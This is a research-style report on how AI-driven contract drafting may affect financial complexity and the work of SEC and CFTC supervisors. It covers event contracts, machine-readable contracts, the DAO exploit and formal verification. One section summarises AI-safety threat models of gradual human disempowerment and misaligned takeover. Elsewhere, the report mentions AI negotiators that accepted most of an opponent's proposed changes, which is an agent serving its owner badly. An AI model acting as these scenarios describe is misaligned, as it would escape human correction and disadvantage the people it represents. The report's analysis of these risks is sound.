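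*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) studies how much detail is worth writing into a contract. In its main example, a purchaser pays a contractor more for more effort but cannot see how productive the contractor is. *Contractibility* means the purchaser's ability to prove that the contractor did less than promised. Its front-end costs come before the work starts and include foreseeing cases and finding words that distinguish them. Its back-end costs come afterwards, when the purchaser gathers evidence of what the contractor did.

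The best contract makes pay vary smoothly with effort if there are only back-end costs, but any front-end cost, however small, limits it to a certain number of tiers of effort and pay. This is because the benefit of adding a tier shrinks faster than the cost of drafting it. When the gap between two tiers is half as wide, adding a tier between them provides roughly an eighth of the benefit but still costs about a quarter as much to draft, so at some point another tier isn't worth adding.

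Corrao and colleagues work out the best number of tiers, to within one, for this example:

- number of tiers ≈ 1 + *β*² / (12 × *α* × *κ*).

Here *κ* is the front-end cost of distinguishing two levels of effort, *β* is how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and *α* is how much contractors differ in productivity. If *α* = *β* = 1 and *κ* = 1/32, the best contract has four tiers. If AI makes drafting 20 times cheaper, the best contract has about 54.

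Those 50 extra tiers add little value for the purchaser. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the purchaser, net of the cost of evidence, the model implies that four tiers provide about 97% of the value of a perfectly detailed contract, before drafting costs. Judges, regulators and everyone else who has to read the contract would face more than 13 times as many tiers for a gain of less than 3%. Cheap drafting could therefore add to a regulator's work even when both parties are honest and the added detail helps them. However, a schedule of 54 evenly spaced payments is long but simple, and a computer could check it easily.

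In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) applies the model to AI and expects cheaper drafting to make contracts more complete. He sees two obstacles. Courts may not accept an AI system's logs or explanations as proof that it broke a contract, and US states forbid non-lawyers from drafting contracts for other people. Corrao and colleagues assume that the purchaser can always get usable evidence at some price, so their model is of little use for analysing a clause that no court could enforce.

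AI could also make contracts shorter. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, points out that AI makes both drafting and lawsuits cheaper. If going to court costs less, people have less reason to address every question in the contract. Thompson expects contracts to become more detailed in property development and infrastructure, where almost any gap is expensive, and less detailed in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. He has no data on how large the two effects are and assumes they are about equal.

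Vokata's method compares a product with a version that has none of the extra conditions, which helps separate helpful detail from harmful detail in a way that counting pages or clauses can't. A condition that raises the advertised return but not the buyer's expected return doesn't benefit the buyer. A comparable test for a business contract is whether a clause settles something the two sides would otherwise have argued about.

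### The argument for runaway complexity

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI fear more broadly that people will stop understanding the institutions they depend on. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. People respond to the harm with better measures and new restrictions, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

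In the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. The process that leads to extinction continues whichever agents carry out its parts, much as a price war continues when one of the firms changes its manager. Kulveit and colleagues made a related case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

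These writers are concerned with far more than securities. Applied to contracts, their argument needs five premises:

- Designing contracts keeps getting cheaper.
- Sellers gain when buyers can't follow the terms.
- Reading does not keep up with writing.
- Contracts do harm in combination, so checking them one at a time isn't enough.
- Competition punishes any seller that holds back.

If each of the five premises were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third. But they are not independent, because progress that makes design cheaper also makes reading cheaper, so evidence for the first premise weakens the case for the third.

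### Cheap design and willing sellers

Design costs are already falling as banks automate pricing and use AI to check documents. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to customise more as a result. Their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that *transaction costs*, such as the costs of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts, shape how firms and markets are organised. AI agents could do much of that work very cheaply.

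The objection is that many buyers want standard contracts because these are easier to resell. Suppose selling a bespoke note early costs 3% of its value and selling a standard one costs 0.1%. A buyer with a one-in-four chance of needing to sell then loses about 0.7% on average by choosing the bespoke note, so its terms must be at least that much better. Professional traders, who sell often, would need a larger advantage. Household buyers mostly hold these products to the end, partly because leaving early is expensive. Resale therefore does little to discourage bespoke design in the household market, where complexity has done the most measurable harm.

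Vokata found that banks mostly reuse standard designs, although regulation leaves them considerable freedom, and suggests that new designs are expensive to explain to brokers and investors. AI could reduce that cost too, by writing the explanations. So far, there is much better evidence that AI will make contracts cheaper and more numerous than that it will lead to many new kinds.

The premise that sellers gain from complexity has the best evidence of the five, at least for products sold to households. Courts and insurers could plausibly reduce that gain by penalising novelty, since a judge's reading of untested wording is hard to predict and an insurer might charge more to cover a firm that uses it. But there is no estimate of this effect to compare with Vokata's $1.6 billion.

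Célérier and Vallée list products from Caisses d'Epargne, BNP Paribas, UBS and Santander whose sale led to fines for misleading investors. The fines were for what firms told customers, so a firm that described a new formula honestly would not have been fined. Fines also tend to come late, because a buyer may not discover a bad result until the product matures, up to ten years after the sale. The cheaper lawsuits Thompson describes might strengthen deterrence if AI helps customers with small losses to sue.

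### Can buyers' AI keep up?

Carlin and Manso (2009), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, start from the observation that investors' sophistication lagged behind the growing complexity of retail finance. If AI produces 20 times as many instruments, reading each one has to take one-twentieth of the work just to keep the total work the same.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could remove profits that depend on customers' mistakes. For instance, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't fit how they use their phone, and an agent that knew their habits could choose a better one. An advertised 18% would also be less likely to sway an agent, which could work out the chance of hitting the barrier and turn the formula into a sentence about likely losses. Evidence from Brazil's independent brokers suggests that a competent reader on the buyer's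 side helps, although the experienced investors who used them gained the most.

Much depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish customers' own agents from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends to them. A platform's agent may have better data but may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. A bank's assistant could explain a note accurately without mentioning a rival's cheaper one. Even an independent agent may serve its owner badly, like the AI negotiators that accepted most of the changes the other side proposed.

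Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to make their prices harder to compare as customers' AI agents improve, and note that websites already tailor content to language models. Price differences between shops persisted after online search made comparison easier, although economists had predicted that they would nearly disappear. The Shahidi chapter is mostly reasoning about what might happen, and it includes no trial in which buyers with AI readers chose better financial products than buyers without them.

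Even a very capable AI agent can't give a buyer information that the documents leave out, and it may not find a well-hidden trap. But the American and Brazilian buyers faced an easier problem. A program that priced the barrier condition would have exposed most of it, so AI could remove much of the harm that economists have measured.

### Do more contracts mean more dangerous combinations?

The evidence that contracts do harm in combination comes from markets where AI did not design them. Mortgage securities failed together in 2008 because they depended on the same house prices, and barriers in products tied to Nvidia could make many dealers sell at once. AI-designed contracts have not yet produced a comparable case, so it is an inference that they would also do harm in combination.

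More variety might even reduce this danger. Suppose banks have sold 1,000 equal-sized notes on one share, all with a barrier at 70% of the share's starting price. If the share falls that far, the dealers have to adjust all their hedges at once. If the barriers are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, each further drop of one percentage point reaches the barriers of only 25 notes. Bespoke contracts spread risk like this only if their designers make different choices. If banks use similar AI tools to search for the most attractive rate, they may settle on the same shares and barriers, even if the wording of the contracts differs.

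AI could help here by translating differently worded contracts into a common form, so that someone can add up what they would pay in a given event. But no buyer's agent can see the contracts that other people hold. A buyer also has little reason to pay for this calculation, because most of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market. Agents that read contracts better could therefore make each purchase safer while still leaving nobody to monitor the total payout.

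### Does competition reward confusion or clarity?

Carlin's model supports the last premise, because in it a seller that makes its prices clear loses customers who would have bought from it by chance. Critch makes the same kind of argument on a larger scale, that competitive pressure continues whatever any one firm decides.

*Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) models how customers can instead push sellers toward a common pricing format. When a choice is difficult, many people consider only the options they can easily compare. If enough customers do this, using the common format becomes the profitable choice, because they never consider a seller with an unusual pricing scheme.

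AI agents could strengthen either tendency. An agent told to skip any product it can't compare with a standard one would apply Gaudeul and Sugden's rule more consistently than a person could. An agent told to find the highest advertised return would reinforce the conditions that Vokata studied. These instructions may matter more than how well the agent reads.

Complexity grew slowly in the European market that Célérier and Vallée studied, where more than 400 distributors competed. The average number of features rose by a little over 15% between 2002 and 2010, a pace at which it would take about 40 years to double. Their count ends well before language models came into use for pricing and documents. Repeating it on notes issued since then would show whether banks are using cheaper design to write more complicated formulas or only to sell more copies of the old ones.

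## How much do regulators see before a new instrument is sold?

Researchers could repeat that count on recent American notes, because banks must file the terms of every registered note with the SEC. Most other new contracts leave a thinner record or none. What a regulator receives, and when, depends on how the contract reaches its buyer:

| Route to market | What US regulators receive | When |
|---|---|---|
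| Structured note under a bank's general registration | The terms of each note | Around the time of sale |
| Derivative on a futures exchange | The terms, with the exchange's statement that they comply with the law | At least one business day before trading |
| Private swap between institutions | Standard data about the trade | After the trade |
| Unregistered note for buyers outside the US | No filing with the SEC | Never |
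| Ordinary commercial contract | Nothing | Never |

None of these routes normally requires a regulator to approve each contract before it is first sold. A regulator that misses a harmful contract may have lacked the legal power to stop it, the data to notice it or the staff to examine it. These gaps need different remedies, since hiring more reviewers doesn't help an agency that has no power to block a sale.

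### Notes under a general registration

A bank that regularly sells notes files one registration statement, which can cover everything it sells for three years. SEC staff may review that statement before it takes effect, although the largest issuers can use a version that takes effect as soon as they file it. For each sale, the bank adds a supplement with that note's terms. Many banks file a preliminary supplement early, as JPMorgan did, but the final one is due up to two business days after the bank sets the price. The SEC can therefore receive the final terms after buyers have committed their money. Its staff read only a selection of the filings, which in total covered nearly 48,000 notes in 2025.

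In September 2026 the SEC relaxed the rules on what some of these documents must contain. Some notes are tied to the shares of a company that has no part in the sale. In a 1996 letter to Morgan Stanley, SEC staff accepted that the bank could give buyers only a brief description of such a company if they could find full information about it elsewhere. SRP reported on September 29 that the SEC had eased disclosure requirements for equity-linked notes, under a framework that covers exchange-traded funds and recently listed shares. A week later the SEC clarified that the framework does not replace the Morgan Stanley letter.

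Supervisors may lose little from this, because banks still have to file each note's payoff formula and listed companies publish their own accounts. That is less certain for notes linked to recently listed shares. These shares have a short price history, so a bank has less data to estimate their future volatility, and the note's value depends heavily on that estimate.

Banks can also avoid registration by selling only to buyers outside the United States, under an exemption called Regulation S. The law firm Mayer Brown's newsletter REVERSEinquiries (2026) describes a March settlement between FINRA and a brokerage firm that had sold unregistered debt, mainly structured products, without an adequate system for complying with the exemption. The SEC has no file of these unregistered notes, so an examiner has to use the broker's own records to find an improper sale to a buyer in the United States.

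### Listing by the next business day

Until 2000, an American futures exchange needed the CFTC's approval before it could list a contract. That year Congress introduced *self-certification*, which lets an exchange list a new contract after filing its own statement that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comments, explains that the agency has to receive the filing only one business day before the listing. An exchange can still ask for approval if it wants more certainty.

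The recent growth of *event contracts* is the clearest test of this system. These contracts trade on prediction markets and typically pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Exchanges listed about five a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021 and similar numbers in the next few years. In 2025 they certified about 1,600, so the CFTC now receives six or seven filings every working day.

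The number of exchanges also rose, from 18 to 23 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Roll Call (2026). K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 12 new exchanges between January 2025 and August 2026, and 14 more applicants waiting. It also reports that the broker Robinhood handled more than 12 billion event contracts in 2025 and 3.4 billion in January 2026 alone. Those billions are units that customers bought and sold, not types of contract like the 1,600.

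*CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom* (Srinivasan, 2026) attributes the surge in filings to a change in regulatory policy, and AI is not known to have caused it. Event contracts also have simpler payoffs than the JPMorgan note, so they test how the system handles many filings rather than complex ones. But if AI made other exchange-traded contracts equally cheap to produce, those contracts could go through the same one-day procedure.

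### One filing, thousands of contracts

The figure of 1,600 understates the number of different bets available, because an exchange can certify a template with blanks. A list of certified contracts that the CFTC published in February 2025 includes "Will model1 be better than model2 on date". Ten AI models make 45 pairs, so with one date a week this template allows 2,340 contracts a year.

Reading the template once is much quicker than reading 2,340 contracts, but a reviewer also needs to know how the exchange will decide who won, because the word "better" doesn't specify that. If the exchange relies on a public ranking, a supervisor needs to know who compiles it and whether a trader could influence the result. The answer may be different for a template that covers elections in several countries, because the source of the official result changes with each country.

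The CFTC has tried to reduce paperwork while keeping this detail. In June 2026 it let exchanges submit one consolidated filing for several contracts, Srinivasan reports. The following month its staff warned that filings based on broad templates made it harder to tell whether an exchange had supplied the analysis the rules require, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026).

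### When the regulator can't stop a sale

The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026) describes the agency's authority over self-certified contracts as limited. The agency can suspend a listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers changing the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement action, for example against an exchange that lists a contract that is easy to manipulate.

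A 2010 law gave the CFTC the power to ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2023 the agency used this power to block election contracts at Kalshi, a prediction market, but a federal court overturned the decision the next year.

CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will apply that public-interest test. The agency must open a review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and the review can last up to 90 days. K&L Gates notes that under the June draft, trading could continue during a review and an exchange could refuse a request to suspend it. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, adds that the draft would treat a review as concluded if the CFTC issued no adverse order,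 so delay would favour the exchange.

A review that opened on the tenth day and took the full 90 days would end 100 days after the listing. By then, a contract on next month's inflation figure would have paid out. A ban would still stop later contracts from the same template, but it would not protect the first buyers.

The CFTC has reasons to accept this. It says event contracts help people hedge risks that no other instrument covers and produce useful forecasts. A hedge is worthless if it becomes available only after the event. Most of the contracts are also probably harmless, and exchanges have a legal duty to list only those that are hard to manipulate. The agency has been more cautious about *perpetual* contracts, which have no expiry date and keep their price in line with an asset's through regular payments between buyers and sellers. A manipulator can target the asset's price at every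 payment instead of only at expiry. Payments every eight hours would create 1,095 opportunities a year. In May 2026 the CFTC permitted a perpetual contract on bitcoin and said that perpetuals on other kinds of asset should go through case-by-case approval.

The CFTC would need a change in the rules or the law to gain a right to suspend trading during a review. More staff or better data would not be enough. By late August 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 21 bills on prediction markets, and none had left committee. Several states are challenging the CFTC in court, arguing that sports contracts are gambling and that states should regulate them.

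### When nobody collects the data

Before 2008, regulators saw even less of private derivatives, because US law did not require sellers to report them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created reporting rules and required swaps with the general public to take place on an exchange. Institutions can still negotiate almost any swap in private, and a US dealer generally has until the end of the next business day to report it to a data repository.

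The report has fields for details such as price, size, dates and parties. The public version also flags extra terms that materially affect the price, but omits the terms themselves. A supervisor can use these records to count unusual swaps and add up their size, then ask for the contracts behind the largest totals. Such records would have shown AIG's $80 billion of CDO swaps, but not necessarily the clause that required AIG to hand over cash after a downgrade.

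Supply agreements, leases and service contracts don't go to a repository. A US-listed company must publish important contracts that fall outside its ordinary business, but a private company doesn't have to. The boundary between these contracts and swaps is hard to draw because the legal definition of a swap includes agreements whose payments depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, the definition would cover a builder's bonus for finishing early, so regulators have had to explain that customary business arrangements are not swaps.

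In October 2026, the CFTC again moved the boundary of what counts as a swap. It excluded licensed sports bookmakers and proposed to include event contracts, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). Every such boundary creates an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage. Two firms that want to bet on the price of steel could word the bet as a supply contract with a price adjustment, hoping to avoid reporting it. An AI system that searches tax law for gaps could also search for such wordings, although nobody has documented a case.

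Regulators can close some data gaps with reporting rules. On November 23, 2026, the CFTC approved one for event contracts on which traders have put up the full amount they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, these contracts move to the reporting system for futures, and exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The data should help investigators find insiders and see who holds large positions, but only after trading has started.

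### Complexity that people still design

Some of the financial structures that supervisors now find hardest to follow are those that fund AI itself. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that stress in one part of the financing network could spread to others. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, had given a related warning in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the board said AI companies and large computing providers had invested in one another, which could amplify losses if their valuations fell.

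An invented example shows how circular financing works:

- A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer.
- The developer pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing.
- The cloud company borrows another $10 billion and spends all $20 billion on the chipmaker's chips.

The chipmaker reports $20 billion of sales and the cloud company reports $10 billion, but only the lenders' $10 billion came from outside the three companies. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and probably some future sales, and the cloud company loses income it needs to repay its debt. A lender that examined only the cloud company would see a signed contract and growing revenue.

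Each of these agreements could be quite simple, but they are investments, purchases and loans between different companies, and no single regulator necessarily receives them all. Executives, lawyers and bankers have long been able to build such arrangements, and neither warning attributes their design to AI. To measure the risk, a supervisor would need to know how much of each company's revenue comes from firms it has funded. Reading the clauses faster would not give the supervisor that figure if the contracts stayed private.

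### What supervisors know about firms' AI

Regulators also have little information on which firms use AI and for what. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and regulators across 151 countries. It worked with bodies including the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reports that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of regulators, and that only two in ten authorities reported advanced adoption of their own.

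Only 24% of the authorities surveyed collected data on AI use in the industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. If all 130 answered, about 31 collected data and 56 had no plans to start in that period. The survey predates most of 2026's models, so firms may have moved further ahead of regulators since.

These figures measure how well authorities track AI, not how well they understand contracts. A structured note pays the same amount whether a lawyer or a program drafted it, and the SEC receives its terms either way. Data on AI use matters more for spotting shared weaknesses. In the survey, 76% of financial institutions said they relied on OpenAI. That reliance makes different banks' notes more likely to share the same barriers, and an authority that had never asked about AI use would have no warning.

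Some authorities collect this information by working directly with firms. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes a programme at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority called AI Live Testing. Firms volunteer evidence on how they test and monitor their AI systems, and the authority looks for gaps in their approach but doesn't test or approve the systems itself. The programme has already run into a problem with AI agents, which can take too many paths for anyone to test them all before use. Because the programme is voluntary, it may also attract the more careful firms, which could make the industry look more careful than it is.

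### When staff have left

The CFTC had 535 employees in February 2026, the fewest in 15 years and about 24% fewer than when President Trump returned to office, according to Blockport's *CFTC Staffing Falls 24% as Insider Risks Rise*. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has asked Congress for $410 million for fiscal 2027, a 12% increase, and plans to expand to 650 employees, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Requests Budget Increase, Defends Enforcement Record*. That would still be fewer than the roughly 700 employees implied by the 24% fall, and part of the increase is for new work on digital assets.

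The number of enforcement cases has fallen much faster than the number of staff. Blockport reports that the agency had 140 enforcement staff in 2025 and has requested money for 108. A letter to GAO published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites 58 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 11 in the 12 months after the change of administration. The loss of staff probably explains only part of this 81% drop, and the rest may reflect new priorities.

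The SEC lost about 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025 and may also have less to spend. The White House has proposed a budget of $2.08 billion for fiscal 2027, down from spending of $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). Enforcement received $694 million in 2025 and is estimated to receive $607 million in 2026. The proposal would raise that to $634 million in 2027 and cut the budget for examining firms by $3 million.

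More money would help most with examining firms and investigating trades, and less with the first reading of event contracts. At the eight hours per review used earlier, 1,600 filings would take 12,800 hours a year, or eight full-time reviewers. The CFTC could spare eight people even now, but they would struggle to meet the deadline. If exchanges filed 40 contracts on a Monday, reading them all by Tuesday would take 40 reviewers. Once a contract is trading, staff also have to watch for manipulation and insider dealing, which is a much bigger job than reading the terms.

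Selig told a House committee in April 2026 that technology lets the smaller CFTC cope, FedScoop reports. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* reports that some former leaders doubt the agency can handle both. It found only eight jobs on the agency's vacancy page, two of them for student volunteers. Headcounts alone can't settle the dispute, and it would help more to know how many filings the staff finish reading before trading begins and how often they ask an exchange to change something.

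## Can machines read the contracts for the supervisor?

An agency that can't read all its filings could have software read them. One way is to write a contract's terms in a form a computer can execute or analyse, called a *machine-readable contract*. The other is to leave the contract in ordinary prose and have an AI system read it. American regulators tried to require machine-readable contracts long before language models could read ordinary prose.

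### The Python proposal

In April 2010 the SEC proposed that most issuers of *asset-backed securities*, which include mortgage securitisations, file their payment rules as a computer program. Bankers call these rules the *waterfall*, because cash runs down from the senior tranche to the junior one. The American Securitization Forum, an industry body that represented both issuers and investors, describes how the program would have worked in its *Supplemental Comment Letter* (2010). Anyone could download its source code, written in Python, a common programming language. A user would enter assumptions about interest rates, defaults and early repayments and load the issuer's data on the loans. The program would then calculate the payments to every tranche until the securities matured.

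The proposal also covered securities backed by other asset-backed securities. According to a footnote in the version printed in the Federal Register (2010), each of those underlying securities would have needed a program as well. An investor could then have run the programs for all the deals instead of reading the millions of pages that Haldane's example implies.

### Three lines and a test

The earlier example of a $100 million loan pool, with tranches of $80 million, $15 million and $5 million, shows what a supervisor could do with such a program. Its payment rule fits in three lines, with amounts in millions of dollars:

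```
senior = min(cash, 80)
middle = min(cash - senior, 15)
junior = cash - senior - middle
```

Here "min" means the smaller of two numbers. If the loans bring in $92 million, the senior holders get $80 million, the middle holders get $12 million and the junior holders get nothing.

Now suppose that whoever wrote the second line forgot to subtract the senior payment, so that it reads "middle = min(cash, 15)". The two versions pay as follows, in the order senior, middle, junior:

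| Cash from the loans | Correct rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 80, 15, 5 | 80, 15, 5 |
| $96 million | 80, 15, 1 | 80, 15, 1 |
| $92 million | 80, 12, 0 | 80, 15, −3 |
| $70 million | 70, 0, 0 | 70, 15, −15 |

The faulty rule gives the right answer until losses exceed $5 million, so in a healthy pool the fault might go unnoticed for years. At $92 million, the rule assigns $95 million to the top two tranches. A reviewer who tried one example with small losses would miss the fault. A computer can try every whole-dollar amount from zero to $100 million, about 100 million cases, in a few minutes at most and report any that produce a negative payment.

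The program replaces reading the payment rules, but it can't estimate how likely the loans are to bring in only $92 million. That harder question depends on the borrowers.

### Why the SEC dropped it

Issuers objected mainly to the legal risk. The program would have been part of the prospectus, so they would have been liable for errors in a tool that investors used for forecasting. One issuer said that a program precise enough to satisfy the SEC would be like "a map as big as the city". Issuers also told the American Securitization Forum that nobody in their industry used Python and that almost no issuer had such a program.

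Software companies that already sold models of these deals pointed out that the proposal mixed two very different programs. A typical waterfall program takes from a few hundred to several thousand lines of code, while the engine that forecasts what borrowers will pay can exceed half a million. Much of the issuers' argument was about the engine, and they conceded that a plain waterfall program could at least be compared with the contract. A rule limited to the waterfall would have been much cheaper, although credit card pools would still have been awkward to model because they keep adding new debts and issuing new securities.

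Investors supported the proposal. They expected code to be more precise than prose, but worried about what would happen if the two conflicted. Some asked whether deals too complicated to model should take place.

The most detailed criticism came later, in a report by the law professor Ryan Bubb attached to an SEC staff memo, *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* (Cheng, 2015). Bubb found the SEC's cost estimate, two hours of work per deal after an initial set-up, implausibly low. He also argued that investors could already license good models from Intex and its competitors, and that the models had not been the problem before 2008. Citigroup packaged mortgage securities itself, yet it held about $41 billion of them in 2007 and had lost $42.9 billion on mortgage-related assets by May 2008. Its assumptions about house prices were wrong, and a better waterfall program would not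 have corrected them.

Intex paid for Bubb's report, and free programs from issuers could have competed with its product. The point about house prices is still sound, and it matches the Lehman forecasts that Foote and colleagues found. But Bubb was writing about investors. A supervisor who wants to know how a fall in house prices would affect 20 banks needs to run the same scenario through all their securities. Free, comparable programs would help with that, even if each bank is happy with the model it rents.

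Intex also gave the SEC a handout that showed a short prose clause for paying five classes of notes in order, next to a Python version of about 20 lines. Intex asked which was more transparent. The prose is more transparent to a person, but only the Python version can be run on 100 million test cases.

The SEC dropped the requirement when it reissued its proposals in August 2011. The final rules of 2014 required data on individual loans for some asset types, but not a program, and they left out private offerings, according to the law firm Skadden's *SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II Rules* (2014). The SEC said then that the idea remained open, according to *At Long Last*, a summary by the law firm Cadwalader.

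Reviving it now would accomplish little for home loans, because a filing rule that covers only registered deals gives a supervisor no information about private ones. No issuer has registered a residential mortgage security since the 2014 rules, and the whole business has moved to the private market, according to Dechert's *SEC Solicits Input on RMBS Disclosure and Registration Requirements* (2025). The SEC is trying to bring issuers back, and in its *Concept Release* (2025) it asks whether to change the loan-by-loan disclosures it requires for these securities.

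### Common languages for derivatives

The Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC and the CFTC to study whether the derivatives industry could describe its contracts in a standard computer-readable form. According to CFTC's *Study*, a page about the project, the aims were to analyse individual contracts by computer and calculate net exposures. The agencies delivered the study in April 2011, as SEC's *Publication of Joint Study on the Feasibility of Mandating Algorithmic Descriptions* (2011) records, and concluded that the technology was good enough to do this. FindKnowDo's *Publication of Joint Study on the Feasibility of Mandating Algorithmic Descriptions* (2011), a summary, adds that the descriptions could be precise enough to form part of a binding contract, but that universal identifiers had to come first and the costs needed more study.

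Regulators have since introduced standard codes for firms, trades and types of derivative, but they have not required the full terms of each derivative to be written as a program. Two private projects went further than the regulators.

ACTUS, short for Algorithmic Contract Types Unified Standards, began after the 2008 crisis. Its founders observed that most financial contracts follow one of about 30 payment patterns, and the project publishes an algorithm for each. A user supplies the terms and a scenario, and the algorithm lists the payments. For example, a three-year loan of $1,000 with a floating rate that starts at 5% pays $50, $50 and $1,050 if rates don't change. If rates rise by two percentage points after the first year, it pays $50, $70 and $1,070. A supervisor could apply that rise to a million contracts from different banks and add up the results, even if the banks' lawyers had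 worded the contracts differently.

ACTUS is weak on new kinds of payoff, because somebody has to build each one from existing patterns or write another algorithm before the total can include it. Researchers and software developers use ACTUS, but no major regulator appears to require it.

The Common Domain Model has got closer to daily use. ISDA, the main trade association for derivatives, published the first version in 2018. It describes products and the events in a trade's life, such as an amendment or an early termination, so that both sides' computers record them the same way. Its clearest regulatory use so far is in reporting. Banks used to interpret each reporting rule separately, but ISDA's members now agree on one interpretation and publish it as code. BNP Paribas used that code when revised CFTC rules took effect in late 2022, and ISDA has since extended it to other countries' rules,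 including those of the European Union, Britain and Japan.

Shared code makes banks' reports easier to add up. However, one misreading of a rule can put the same mistake in every report. That mistake is easier to correct than a different one in each report, but harder to find because the reports all agree.

### The DAO

A contract can be public and executable and still surprise the people who rely on it. The DAO, an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in the spring of 2016, raised about $150 million. Its terms were a program anyone could read, and according to its website, the program overrode any description in words. On June 17, someone used the program to withdraw about $50 million of other people's money.

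The flaw was in the order of three steps. In simplified form, a withdrawal worked like this:

- Check that the investor has a balance.
- Send the money.
- Set the balance to zero.

On Ethereum the receiver can be a program, which starts running when money arrives. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The fund had not yet reached the third step, so the attacker's recorded balance was unchanged and the fund paid again. Someone with $100 in the fund could withdraw $2,000 by repeating this until the fund had paid 20 times. Swapping the last two steps would have prevented the attack.

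Five days before the theft, a founder of the company behind the program assured investors that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of their money at risk. He had access to every line of the code, and each line was easy to understand. The problem was what another program could do after one line ran and before another did.

The program wasn't final either, because in July most Ethereum users adopted a change to the blockchain that moved the money back. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, had argued that the withdrawals were legitimate because the terms allowed them. Investors had raised the same difficulty about the SEC's proposal in 2010, since someone has to decide whether the code or the prose is the contract when the two disagree.

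### What a proof adds

Testing the three-line rule covers only the amounts that the computer tries. *Formal verification* produces a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. For the correct rule the argument is short:

- The senior payment is never more than the cash, so what remains is zero or more.
- The middle payment is never more than what remains, so the junior payment is zero or more.
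- The junior payment is whatever is left, so the three payments always add up to the cash.

The same reasoning breaks down at the second step for the faulty rule, which points straight to the mistake.

Proofs about real software are far longer, and few projects have had the resources to produce them. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years to verify.

Payment rules are much smaller than an operating system kernel, so proving things about them should take far less work. An AI system could also write the proofs, and officials wouldn't have to trust it, because a small, separate program checks each proof.

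But a proof covers only the property that somebody stated. Suppose a rule pays the junior tranche first and the senior tranche last. It never makes a negative payment, and its payments add up to the cash, so both properties above hold and the proof succeeds. To catch the mistake, someone has to think of a third property, that the junior holders get nothing until the senior holders are paid in full. The leak of cash to junior holders that Ghent and colleagues suspected was within the payment rules, so proving that a program followed those rules would not have revealed it.

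An attempt to prove that no investor could take out more than they owned would have exposed the DAO's flaw, provided the proof described Ethereum accurately, including the recipient's ability to call back into the contract mid-payment. With an ordinary contract, a proof about the program can miss problems in the outside world. A proof about the JPMorgan note's formula, for example, would not establish whether the index levels fed into it were correct or whether JPMorgan could pay.

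### What supervisors use now

Most contracts exist only as prose, and nobody is likely to rewrite them all as programs, so supervisors are turning to AI that reads documents. The European Central Bank's staff have Athena, which searches and compares banks' documents, and Heimdall, which reads the questionnaires banks submit when they appoint directors. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on December 4 that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

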